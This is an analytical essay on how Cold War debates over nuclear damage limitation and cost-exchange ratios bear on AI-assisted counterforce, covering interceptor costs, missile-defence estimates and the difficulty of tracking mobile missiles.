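# Lessons from Cold War damage-limitation debates for AI-enabled counterforce

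## What were the damage-limitation debates, and what is AI-enabled counterforce?

In the damage-limitation debates, which ran from the early 1960s to the end of the Cold War, American officials and strategists argued about whether the United States could destroy enough Soviet nuclear weapons, on the ground or in flight, to make a nuclear war much less deadly for Americans, and whether it should try. They argued mostly about cost and how Moscow would respond, but also about whether preparing to survive a nuclear war made one more likely. Artificial intelligence has revived these questions because it may help a state find and destroy nuclear weapons that concealment has so far protected. The questions now concern China at least as much as Russia.

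### Limiting damage and disarming an opponent

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons, and the systems that control them, instead of its cities. It is one form of damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an opponent could do in a nuclear war. Missile defence also limits damage, by shooting at warheads in flight, as does civil defence, by sheltering the population. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, grouped all three together in a December 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, which the National Security Archive has published. He wrote that counterforce attacks on launch sites and airfields help only if they arrive before the missiles and bombers have left.

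A state's second-strike force is the part of its arsenal that it expects to survive an attack and be able to use in retaliation. A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to leave the opponent unable to retaliate with any significant force. Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, treated it as the core of deterrence. What counted as unacceptable was a judgement. According to the budget director, Kermit Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, McNamara's test in 1963 was the ability to destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million people) and half of industry, along with the government and its military controls.

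A first strike can greatly limit the damage an opponent can do without disarming it. Suppose an opponent has 200 warheads, each able to kill 200,000 people, and a first strike destroys 90 percent of them. The number of people the opponent can kill falls from 40 million to 4 million, which is an enormous success as damage limitation. But the strike has failed to disarm the opponent, which can still hit twenty cities and now has every reason to. To disarm it, the attacker would also have to destroy the last twenty warheads, which are likely to be the ones it could not find.

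Actual estimates followed this pattern, but with less successful first strikes. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a paper for the 1968 budget, McNamara estimated that a Soviet attack on both military and urban targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45 percent of the American population. If the United States struck first, the figure was still 28 percent, or about 56 million people. Striking first would have reduced American deaths, but it would have come nowhere near disarming the Soviet Union.

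### The debate in outline

Through the 1950s the United States had far more bombers and warheads than the Soviet Union, and its war plans counted on destroying much of the Soviet bomber force on its airfields. Global Security Review's *A History of Damage Limitation in U.S. Nuclear War Planning* recounts that planners focused on air defence at home until it became clear that Moscow would rely mainly on missiles.

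McNamara took office in 1961 interested in how to fight a nuclear war in a controlled way. In June 1962, in what is now known as his "No Cities" speech, he argued that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim to destroy Soviet military forces and spare civilians. The speech caused an uproar, partly because people feared that a "limited" nuclear war would look easier to start, and he soon played the idea down. By 1963 assured destruction had become the main justification for the American force.

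The Pentagon's justification for its missile programme changed much more than the planned size of the force. An official described the shift in a comment on the Pentagon's August 1963 plan, which the State Department later published. The Pentagon defended the programme in 1961 as a controlled counterforce capability, in 1962 as a way to limit damage if deterrence failed, and in 1963 as assured destruction. The planned number of long-range missiles was 1,987 in the first budget, 2,163 in the second and 1,972 in the third. The official suspected that these totals might simply be the lowest the armed services would accept.

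In his paper for the 1968 budget, McNamara considered three options: assured destruction alone, assured destruction with a light addition of damage-limiting forces, or a major programme to keep American deaths very low whatever Moscow did. He rejected the major programme as very expensive and probably infeasible. He also conceded that the forces he was buying for assured destruction would themselves limit damage substantially, so nobody was proposing to give up counterforce entirely.

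Counterforce returned to the centre of US policy in the 1970s. In 1974 the Nixon administration called for limited strike options against military targets, and in 1980 President Carter's Presidential Directive 59 put more weight on targeting Soviet forces and leadership, partly because few officials believed that a president would answer a limited attack by destroying cities. The Reagan administration then fielded more accurate missiles and in 1983 announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence. Neither superpower acquired the ability to disarm the other.

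### The arguments for and against

Supporters of damage limitation argued that deterrence could fail because it depends on an adversary's state of mind, which nobody can guarantee. If it did fail, reducing the death toll from 80 million to 50 million would save 30 million people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar argument for Nike-X, the missile defence then in development. They held that saving some lives and giving some protection to the retaliatory force would justify the expense.

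McNamara's main answer, according to the State Department's summary of the documents, was that Moscow would add just enough offensive weapons to overwhelm Nike-X, and the United States would have spent billions for no real gain. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, he wrote that a missile defence designed to counter a Soviet attack would not reduce the risk of such an attack or meaningfully reduce the damage from one.

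The case for buying more missiles depended heavily on that prediction. The comment on the 1963 plan includes an estimate that 250 extra Minuteman missiles (the standard American land-based missile) would cut American deaths from 84.5 million to 81 million, given adequate fallout shelters and enough warning to hit the Soviet force in time. Its author thought the difference fairly small. But the missiles would have cost about a billion dollars over five years, or less than $300 for each life saved in the event of war. That would be a very low price if the Soviet Union did nothing, but the missiles would be worth very little if it built a few dozen more of its own. The main question was therefore which side could afford to keep building longest, rather than how to value lives, and the Pentagon tried to answer it with a 1964 cost study.

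The other objection was that damage limitation could cause a war. Counterforce works far better before the opponent has launched, so when both sides have a lot of it, each gains by striking first if it thinks war is likely. Strategists call this crisis instability. A partial missile defence makes this worse, because it could not stop a full attack but might stop the weakened, disorganised retaliation of a force that had already been hit, and the other side would know this. On paper, American policy excluded pre-emption, and the Pentagon's 1983 report to Congress did so explicitly. Supporters replied that counterforce was still useful in a second strike, because the Soviet Union would probably hold weapons in reserve that the United States could destroy.

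Critics of damage limitation risked contradicting themselves by arguing that it was both useless and dangerously tempting. If Moscow could cheaply offset every American gain, neither side would gain much by striking first. The two objections are consistent only if leaders might believe in an advantage that did not exist, or if a real advantage lasted for a few years before the other side caught up. Both possibilities are plausible, and both matter again with AI.

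### Two ways AI enters

AI-enabled counterforce is counterforce that uses AI either directly, to process sensor data, find and track targets, or plan strikes, or indirectly, to speed the development of the systems that do these things.

On the first route AI works inside the chain of operations. Take a missile on a large truck that leaves its garrison in a crisis:

1. Sensors collect images, radar returns and radio signals over a wide area.
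2. Software or an analyst detects something that could be a vehicle of the right size.
3. Someone or something identifies it as a missile launcher, and not a timber lorry or a decoy.
4. The attacker tracks it without a break, through forests, tunnels and bad weather. (Keeping track of an identified target in this way until a weapon can reach it is called custody.)
5. Commanders decide whether to strike and with what.
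6. The weapon arrives while the launcher is still where the attacker thinks it is.

If any step fails, the attacker loses the launcher. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that second-strike forces survive largely because they are so hard to find and track for long enough to hit. They thought machine learning could in principle help by sifting large amounts of data, but cautioned that a disarming strike needs the answers in real time.

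Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is more confident and offers an analogy from car insurance. An insurer's phone app records where, when and how fast a customer drives, and the company uses this to build a pattern of life good enough to tell a parent's driving from a teenager's. Bracken argues that AI can build similar patterns for submarines, mobile missiles and other targets that survive by moving, by combining sensors in space, drones, computer vision and hacked phones. The analogy explains the method well but understates the difficulty, since the driver installed the app in return for a discount, while a missile crew is trying to leave no such trail.

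It is hard to tell from public sources how far armed forces already use AI in this way. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, judge that AI already contributes to many of the systems through which states control their own nuclear forces. They think its main role there is probably in support work, such as maintenance and training simulators, rather than in targeting or launch decisions. Finding another state's missiles is a separate activity, carried out mostly by intelligence agencies and conventional forces.

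On the second route, AI speeds the research, design and production of sensors and weapons, which doesn't require access to targeting data. In submarine hunting, for example, the first route includes using AI to pick out a submarine's faint sound in existing underwater recordings, while the second includes using it to help engineers design a cheap drone that carries microphones and help a factory make thousands of them. Work on the first route is limited by what existing sensors can physically detect. Work on the second could change that limit, but someone still has to build and deploy the hardware, which takes longer than updating software. The side hiding its forces can also use both routes, to make better decoys or quieter submarines. Bracken's general view of competition in new technology is that early performance is very uncertain and no advantage lasts long, because rivals copy or counter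 it.

### Who is exposed now

How much any of this threatens a country depends on where it keeps its weapons. The figures below come from Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split of Russia's land-based missiles between silos and mobile launchers comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The US and Russian figures cover warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. The Chinese figures cover warheads assigned to each type of launcher, though nearly all of those warheads are in storage in peacetime.

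| Basing | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 400 launchers, 400 warheads | 126 launchers, about 334 warheads | 343 launchers, about 221 warheads |
| Mobile missiles on land | None | 198 launchers, about 558 warheads | 132 intercontinental launchers, about 188 warheads; 300 intermediate-range launchers, about 100 warheads |
| Missile submarines (SSBNs) | 14 submarines, 280 launchers, about 970 warheads | 13 submarines, 208 launchers, about 704 warheads | 6 submarines, 72 launchers, about 72 warheads |
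| Bombers | 65 aircraft, about 300 warheads | 60 aircraft, about 200 warheads | 20 aircraft, about 20 warheads |

These are outside estimates, and they are getting less certain because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces, expired in February 2026. China's silo count overstates the number of missiles it has in silos. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which hold most of the silos in the table.

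AI does little to help an attacker against silos and bomber bases, because the attacker already knows where they are. A silo missile survives if its silo withstands the blast or if it is launched before the attack lands, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. Better detection would threaten mobile launchers and submarines at sea. These carry about 70 percent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. The American share is close to 60 percent, all of it on submarines, and China has assigned a similar proportion of its warheads to mobile launchers and submarines.

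China's position is still by far the weakest of the three because its arsenal is small. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would remain, compared with about 62 if it destroyed the same share of China's entire stockpile of roughly 620. China's margin is even thinner at sea. American officials have privately said that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads, and one submarine has twelve missiles. But the gap is narrowing, as China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, ties this growth to Chinese leaders' view of who their main adversary is.

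### Four findings from the Cold War

Four findings from the American and Soviet experience bear on what AI might do to forces like these.

- Protecting a retaliatory force cost less than threatening it. AI would reverse this if it made finding and striking cheaper faster than it made hiding, hardening and adding weapons cheaper.
- Hiders generally kept enough of their forces safe to retaliate, although seekers sometimes did better than outsiders knew. AI bears directly on this contest, and on both sides of it.
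- Rivals misjudged each other's capabilities. McNamara wrote that Moscow seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, while his own estimates left tens of millions of Americans dead after such a strike. Software is harder to photograph than a missile, so AI could widen errors of this kind.
- A first strike kept its appeal. American officials went on buying and planning for counterforce long after McNamara had set out the case against relying on it, and better target-finding would give their successors a new reason to do so.

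## Would AI make it cheaper to threaten nuclear forces than to protect them?

The Cold War finding that protecting a retaliatory force cost less than threatening it rests on a measure called the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = what one side must spend to cancel an addition to the other side's force ÷ what that addition cost

If a state buys another missile for $1 million and its rival needs $10 million of interceptors to stop it, the ratio is 10. Above 1, the rival falls further behind with each round of spending. Below 1, the state buying missiles does. (The state that hopes to disarm the other, the attacker, also buys the interceptors, since it expects to face whatever survives its first strike. The defender is the state trying to keep a second-strike force.)

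The ratio compares the next purchase on each side, not total budgets. A state deciding whether to answer a rival's new missiles cares about what the answer will cost, since it can't recover money already spent. Averages can also mislead, because the first steps in limiting damage are usually the cheapest. A government that has saved many lives with fallout shelters may be unable to save many more at any sensible price.

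### The 1964 study

Air Force Brigadier General Glenn Kent led the Pentagon's main attempt to measure the ratio, working for Harold Brown, the director of defense research and engineering. His team finished its first study, *Damage Limiting*, in January 1964. *Damage Limiting* showed that missile defence or bomber defence alone was worthless against a mixed attack, because the Soviets would hit each city with whichever weapon it was not defended against. McNamara then ordered a larger study, with contributions from each armed service.

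In that larger study, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), Kent's team asked what percentage of Americans would survive if Moscow spent x dollars on killing them and Washington spent y dollars on saving them. For each of six ways of limiting damage (shelters, missile defence, two kinds of bomber defence, anti-submarine warfare and counterforce strikes), they worked out the cost of offsetting another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. They then moved money between the six until the last dollar spent on each bought the same result, which gave the cheapest American programme against a given Soviet force.

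Three assumptions mattered a lot: that Soviet planners knew where the defences were and aimed to kill as many people as possible, that Soviet weapons cost what American manufacturers would have charged for them, and that, in the main case, American missiles reached the Soviet silos while every silo still held its missile.

These were the results against a $37 billion Soviet force of missiles, submarines and bombers. The death estimates use the study's projected population of 210 million.

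| Americans surviving | Americans killed | US spending ÷ Soviet spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 million | 0.4 |
| 60% | 84 million | 0.6 |
| 70% | 63 million | 0.8 |
| 80% | 42 million | 1.2 |
| 85% | about 32 million | 1.4 |

The cost of limiting damage rose steeply with the share of the population to be saved. Fallout shelters for the whole country cost $5.2 billion and saved 20 to 30 percent of the population under a wide range of attacks. After that, using defences around cities to cancel another thousand pounds of payload cost $9.5 million at 70 percent survival and $67 million at 90 percent. The ratio also depended on the mix of Soviet weapons. Across all the forces that Kent's team tried, it ran from about 0.75 to 1.5 at 70 percent survival and from 1.2 to 2.2 at 85 percent. It was generally worst for the United States when Moscow chose to put everything into land-based missiles,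 as it was free to do.

These ratios compare total spending, which makes damage limitation look better than it was at the margin. Keeping 70 percent of Americans alive cost $31.2 billion against $24 billion of Soviet land-based missiles, a ratio of 1.3. If the Soviet Union spent $30 billion on those missiles, the American cost rose to $45 billion. The United States would therefore have had to spend another $13.8 billion to offset another $6 billion of Soviet spending, a ratio of 2.3.

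The cost ratios were even worse for the Soviet Union. To keep 70 percent of its people alive after American retaliation, it would have had to spend 3.2 times what the American force cost. Keeping 80 percent alive would have taken 5.9 times the cost of that force. The Soviet ratios were worse partly because the United States had already paid for many of its weapons, and Kent's team left most of that money out of the American cost.

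In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalled showing McNamara worse ratios than the published ones, about 2 at 70 percent survival and probably 6 at 90 percent. He attributed the difference to the published ratios' use of the official exchange rate for the rouble. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a study that priced Soviet weapons as if they were American products. The difference between total and marginal costs may account for some of the gap.

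As Kent remembered it, McNamara responded that this was a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid. Critics would point out that 70 percent survival still meant some 60 million dead. McNamara preferred to negotiate limits on nationwide defences, the idea behind the later ABM Treaty. Yet the summary of the study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost. Both conclusions fit the numbers, because the summary considered what the United States could afford against a given Soviet force, while McNamara was considering where the spending would stop if Moscow kept responding.

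Kent's study gave McNamara a reason to refuse the big programmes, but Kent went too far in thinking it had removed damage limitation from McNamara's stated objectives. In his December 1964 memorandum to Johnson, published by the National Security Archive, McNamara wrote that once the United States had assured destruction, any further offensive forces had to be justified by their contribution to limiting damage.

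The ratio became an explicit test in the 1980s. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, said that new missile defences had to be survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The second condition meant that adding defences had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add the missiles needed to overcome them. In practice, this requires a ratio below 1. The conditions are linked, because a defence that the opponent can cheaply shoot down is not cost-effective.

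### Could AI invert the ratio?

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could make nuclear forces cheaper to threaten than to protect. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, because the attacker would have to track submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos and intercept whatever was left, all at once. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country well ahead in AI would get most of the savings while its rival kept paying the old prices. The rival could still add silos and submarines, but each might cost it more than the attacker would spend to defeat it.

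In his illustration, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

The result also depends heavily on how the defender's costs change. All the figures in this table are illustrative, not estimates of what real weapons cost.

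| Case | Defender adds | Attacker spends to cancel it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Missile, $1 million | $10 million | 10 |
| Pimpale's illustration: only the attacker's costs fall, a hundredfold | Missile, $1 million | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| (a) Only the attacker's costs fall, tenfold | Missile, $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| (b) Both sides' costs fall tenfold | Missile, $100,000 | $1 million | 10 |
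| (c) The attacker's costs fall tenfold, the defender's threefold | Missile, about $333,000 | $1 million | About 3 |
| (d) The attacker's costs fall a hundredfold, and the defender adds decoys | Decoy, $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 |

The first five rows follow a simple rule:

new ratio = old ratio × (factor by which the defender's costs fall ÷ factor by which the attacker's costs fall)

If the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's starts at 10, the attacker's costs have to fall by more than ten times the factor by which the defender's fall before the ratio drops below 1. Cheaper engineering that benefits both sides equally leaves the ratio unchanged. Pimpale's argument therefore needs a large gap in AI between the two countries that lasts long enough to build the weapons. A defender some way behind in AI could still undermine the argument by cutting its own costs to a third.

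Case (d) shows that even a hundredfold cut may not be enough, but only if the decoys work. Kent's team assumed that a Soviet missile aimed at a defended city would carry five small warheads and 22 decoys that the defence could not distinguish from the warheads. If an attacker's AI could pick out the real warheads, the attacker would stop wasting interceptors on decoys and the ratio would return to 0.1. AI could also help the defender design better decoys, so its net effect on the ratio is uncertain.

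### How far would costs fall?

Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold cut comes largely from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales took another 21 or 22 percent. He regards most of this as desk work that AI could do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to producing what they sold, including factory work, materials and launch operations.

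If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale reasonably answers that the price of bought-in parts also covers a lot of desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Much of the rest is the cost of design and testing, spread over a small number of units. A very large fall in the cost of such parts is plausible.

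Research and development is mostly a one-off cost. When an attacker buys tens of thousands of interceptors, that cost is divided among all of them, and each additional interceptor costs mainly materials, factory labour and the launch. The cost-exchange ratio depends on this marginal cost, which AI that makes research cheaper would lower much less than the cost of entering the race.

A better argument for the attacker is that AI may mostly save design work, which the attacker needs more of. The attacker needs new things, such as sensors and interceptors that nobody has yet built in quantity, while the defender can keep building the silos and missiles it already knows how to build. If so, the attacker would have more to gain even when both sides have equally good AI. That would make something like case (c) more likely than case (b), but the ratio would still be above 1.

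### Why missile defence and a first strike go together

In the illustrations so far, missile defence faces a full attack rather than the weakened retaliation that would follow a first strike. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says missile defence is what makes the whole scheme viable, because even a well-executed first strike will probably miss something.

He puts the present American defence at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Against 300 warheads with no decoys, they would stop about 24, or 8 percent. If a first strike had already destroyed 270 of those warheads, the interceptors could engage all of the remaining 30, and fire twice at some. They would then stop about 20, or two thirds, and about ten would still arrive.

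It works in the other direction as well, because counterforce runs into diminishing returns. Kent's team gave an American warhead a 60 percent chance of destroying a missile in its silo. A second warhead raises the chance to 84 percent and a third to about 94 percent, so each adds less than the last. At some point the attacker gets more for its money by intercepting the surviving missiles. In the figures for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, counterforce could offset a mid-sized Soviet missile for $38 million, and missile defence could do so for $80 million if the goal was 80 percent survival.

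But counterforce was cheaper only if Soviet missiles were still in their silos. In one hypothetical case, $54.5 billion of American spending against a $49 billion Soviet force kept 80 percent of Americans alive if the United States struck the silos first. If the Soviet Union fired everything at American cities first, the same spending kept only 56 percent alive, because the money spent on counterforce bought nothing. The Department of Defense's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* warned that submarine missiles could keep the Soviet potential for damage high even if attacks on land-based missiles went very well.

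### What Golden Dome would cost

Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a more realistic guide to present costs than a $10 million interceptor. Its most ambitious part is a fleet of orbiting interceptors that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads and decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute report (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), estimates how many interceptors the fleet would need.

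The answer is a lot, because a satellite in low orbit can't hover over a silo field, and at any moment nearly all of the fleet is somewhere else. Take Hami, the densest of China's new silo fields, with 110 silos:

1. The missile's engines burn for about 190 seconds.
2. Detecting the launch and assigning an interceptor takes perhaps 30 seconds, which leaves 160.
3. At 4 kilometres per second, an interceptor can cover 640 kilometres in that time.
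4. Only about one interceptor in 250 is close enough, so meeting 110 missiles at once takes more than 27,000 interceptors.

The same assumptions about speed and reaction time give these results for three threats:

| Threat | Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Yearly cost of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One North Korean mobile missile base, with hypothetical fast-burning missiles | 4 | 5,646 | $24.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
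| China's silo field at Hami | 110 | 27,319 | $117.7 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Russia's largest field for its heavy Sarmat missile | 34 | 2,646 | $11.4 billion | $2.3 billion |

Even these figures favor the United States. They are based on one interceptor per missile, with no allowance for misses, at $1.3 million each, while the Navy's current SM-3 Block IIA costs $27 million to $30 million. The Russian case looks cheap partly because it counts interceptions up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when a missile may already have released most of its warheads.

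For Hami, the initial cost is just over $1 billion for each Chinese missile. China would come out ahead on cost if it could add a missile and silo to that field for less than $1 billion, which it surely can. Launching the satellites accounts for about 70 percent of the total, so even if AI made the interceptors free, the total would fall only from $118 billion to about $82 billion. If launches and interceptors both became ten times cheaper, the cost per Chinese missile would be about $107 million, and which side came out ahead would depend on what China pays for a missile and silo. Launch prices could fall even without AI, since SpaceX reportedly spends about a fifth of what it now charges for a Falcon 9 launch.

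In his longer essay, Pimpale imagines around 100,000 interceptors in space, which he thinks AI could bring within a superpower's normal defence budget. At the same low-end prices, they would cost about $430 billion, plus $86 billion a year for replacements. A tenfold cut would lower that to $43 billion and less than $9 billion a year, which the United States could afford. So he is probably right that a superpower could afford the fleet, if he is right about the tenfold cut and it extends to rockets. Combining the fleet with a first strike would save even more. If only 11 of the 110 missiles at Hami survived to launch, about 2,700 interceptors would be enough, and they would cost roughly $12 billion before any savings from AI.

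AI could also contribute directly by identifying launches faster. Lair and colleagues estimate that cutting the reaction time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the fleet needed for Hami from about 33,000 to 23,000. But a 15-second reaction time would leave almost no time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

The country protecting its missiles has cheap ways to respond. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. For Hami, this would leave an interceptor 70 seconds instead of 160, and the fleet would have to be nearly five times as large. To get this benefit, China would have to replace a few hundred missiles, while the United States would have to add some 100,000 satellites. China could also launch cheap unarmed missiles to use up interceptors, or attack the satellites.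 A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. The real advantage is likely to be smaller, because existing Chinese and Russian anti-satellite missiles are probably much more expensive than the weapons in that study.

Past claims that a defence passed Nitze's test are a reason for caution. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two physicists who supported space-based defence, argued in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier American plan for interceptors in orbit, would be cost-effective at the margin. They assumed the interceptors would have about 600 seconds to hit a Soviet SS-18 missile before it released all its warheads. Lair and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds, and an interception near the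 end of the 600 seconds would have come after the missile had released most of its warheads. A favourable cost ratio can depend on a single assumption about missiles that the other side is able to change.

### What the ratio leaves out

A rich state can accept a bad cost ratio. If cancelling a missile costs twice as much as adding one, a state that can spend three times as much as its rival will still come out ahead. The United States might well decide to pay $6 billion to cancel each North Korean missile in the table, since North Korea could not afford to keep adding them for long. Kent's team acknowledged that their ratios did not show the relative strain on the American and Soviet economies. The strain on the American economy would have been considerable. Global Security Review cites a 1965 Pentagon estimate that a system to protect 75 percent of the population would cost $35 billion,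 more than two thirds of the annual defence budget. The United States can't count on outspending China, which Pimpale himself thinks has the stronger industrial base.

The ratio also leaves out the time it takes to build hardware. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics, which means much of the physical work would happen at roughly today's speed and price. He also accepts that AI stops accelerating research once a project is waiting for experiments. A state could therefore have a favourable ratio on paper for years before it had the weapons, and its rival would be adding missiles in the meantime.

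The cost ratio may overstate the defender's advantage when the attacker's task is finding targets rather than intercepting missiles. Each interceptor can deal with only one missile, so countering more missiles takes more interceptors. But a satellite network that can reliably track 100 mobile launchers can probably track 110 at very little extra cost, and the attacker then needs only a few more weapons to hit the additional launchers. If such a network worked, building more launchers would be a poor response, and the defender would have to defeat the sensors instead, for example with decoys on the ground. AI seems most likely to change the old cost balance here, because the main cost is in making the network work at all.

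A ratio below 1 means that the attacker can afford to keep up with its rival, on average and over time, but not that a first strike would succeed. Kent's published ratio of 0.8 was in America's favour at 70 percent survival, but that survival rate would still have meant 63 million American deaths.

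## Can AI find mobile missiles?

A network that could reliably track mobile launchers would undo much of the cost advantage that defenders had in the Cold War. Most outside experts then thought American intelligence was far from having such a network. They were probably too confident, though there is less evidence against their view for mobile missiles than for submarines.

### What the United States could do by 1989

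The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a large truck, in 1985, and was also developing the SS-24, which travelled by rail. Civilian analysts generally thought American intelligence could not track either missile, because a launcher could move after a satellite photographed it and would rarely use its radio. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues from declassified histories and other public sources that this view was seriously wrong.

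Outside experts had made a similar mistake before. In the 1950s most strategists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did much of the early work on nuclear war, believed the United States didn't know where the Soviet air bases were. But the Air Force knew a good deal about them. Project Wringer alone had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, complained in 1960 that his colleagues had come across as "a set of babes in the woods".

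In July 1985 President Reagan issued a directive calling for an urgent programme to attack "relocatable targets". A declassified National Security Agency (NSA) history records that the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. That would have been enough to limit damage but not to disarm the Soviet Union.

Much of the effort went into intercepting radio communications. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, at least one security vehicle and a support vehicle with a field kitchen, and their crews all had reasons to talk to each other or to headquarters. Satellites could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, which was too imprecise for an efficient attack. Reading the messages would have been far more useful. If a crew used a site's code name to report arriving there, and analysts had already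 worked out where that site was, the analysts would know exactly where to aim. Long and Green think crews probably did report their positions from time to time.

The United States also tried to build a stealthy drone that could fly high over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. It was very expensive, and Washington cancelled it when the Cold War ended. The Air Force meanwhile looked for ways to retarget its missiles faster, and a 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time for ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes.

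It is hard to know how well any of this worked. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that the United States had located SS-24 trains in the 1980s by intercepting coded radio traffic. Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, also says the NSA intercepted SS-24 communications, along with those of the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile. But government censors removed two whole pages on mobile missiles from the NSA's history. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but predicted that sceptics would object to how often they write "likely", "could" and "suggestive", which is a fair objection in the case of mobile missiles.

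Long and Green claim that American intelligence was far better than most experts believed, but they take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any point. Its success would also have depended on how hard Soviet silos were and how quickly Soviet forces could launch. They stress that analysts have to watch a force for a long time to learn how it deploys, so a state can't wait for a crisis to start the work.

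### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

The usual evidence that mobile missiles are hard to find comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers and couldn't confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile one.

Long and Green give five reasons for thinking this a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles:

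- American intelligence had done almost nothing to study the Scud force beforehand, and had not identified the launch sites and hiding places.
- Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which gave eavesdroppers little to work with.
- The attackers used aircraft with conventional bombs. A nuclear missile arrives faster than an aircraft and doesn't need such an exact location.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide.
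- The Scuds carried inaccurate conventional warheads and couldn't reach the United States, so coalition pilots had less reason to take risks.

Better preparation would surely have improved the results, but Long and Green's point about communications is weaker than it seems. They argue that a nuclear state would be reluctant to rely on landlines and couriers, because this would slow retaliation and might cut off the crews if an attack destroyed the government. Those are real drawbacks, but a state that fears a disarming strike may accept slower retaliation if it is more certain. China, which says it would use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack, has less need for speed than most nuclear states.

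Technology has also improved since 1991. In Iraq after 2003, American intelligence learned to locate someone making a phone call by combining signals from ground antennas, aircraft and satellites in real time. The United States now has stealth drones. It also has ground sensors, small enough to pass for rocks, that can detect a heavy vehicle from its sound, vibration or magnetic field. Long and Green think a stealth drone could follow launchers in real time over countries with weak air defences, such as North Korea. Over Russia or China, it would have to avoid the most heavily defended areas. One of these drones came down in Iran in 2011.

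### From a satellite pass to a destroyed launcher

Destroying a launcher requires coverage, detection, identification, custody and a strike. AI helps most with detection and identification, and less with coverage and the strike, where the limits are mainly physical.

AI can search optical satellite images for mobile missiles only if the satellites can take them, which requires daylight and fairly clear skies. These conditions occur together for about 30 percent of all hours over land, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Using hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that optical satellites could have seen all four at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

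Radar works at night and through cloud, so most of the debate is about radar satellites. Radar can image the ground in detail, including parked vehicles, or detect moving vehicles by how their motion changes the echo's frequency. Doing either from orbit over a whole country is expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

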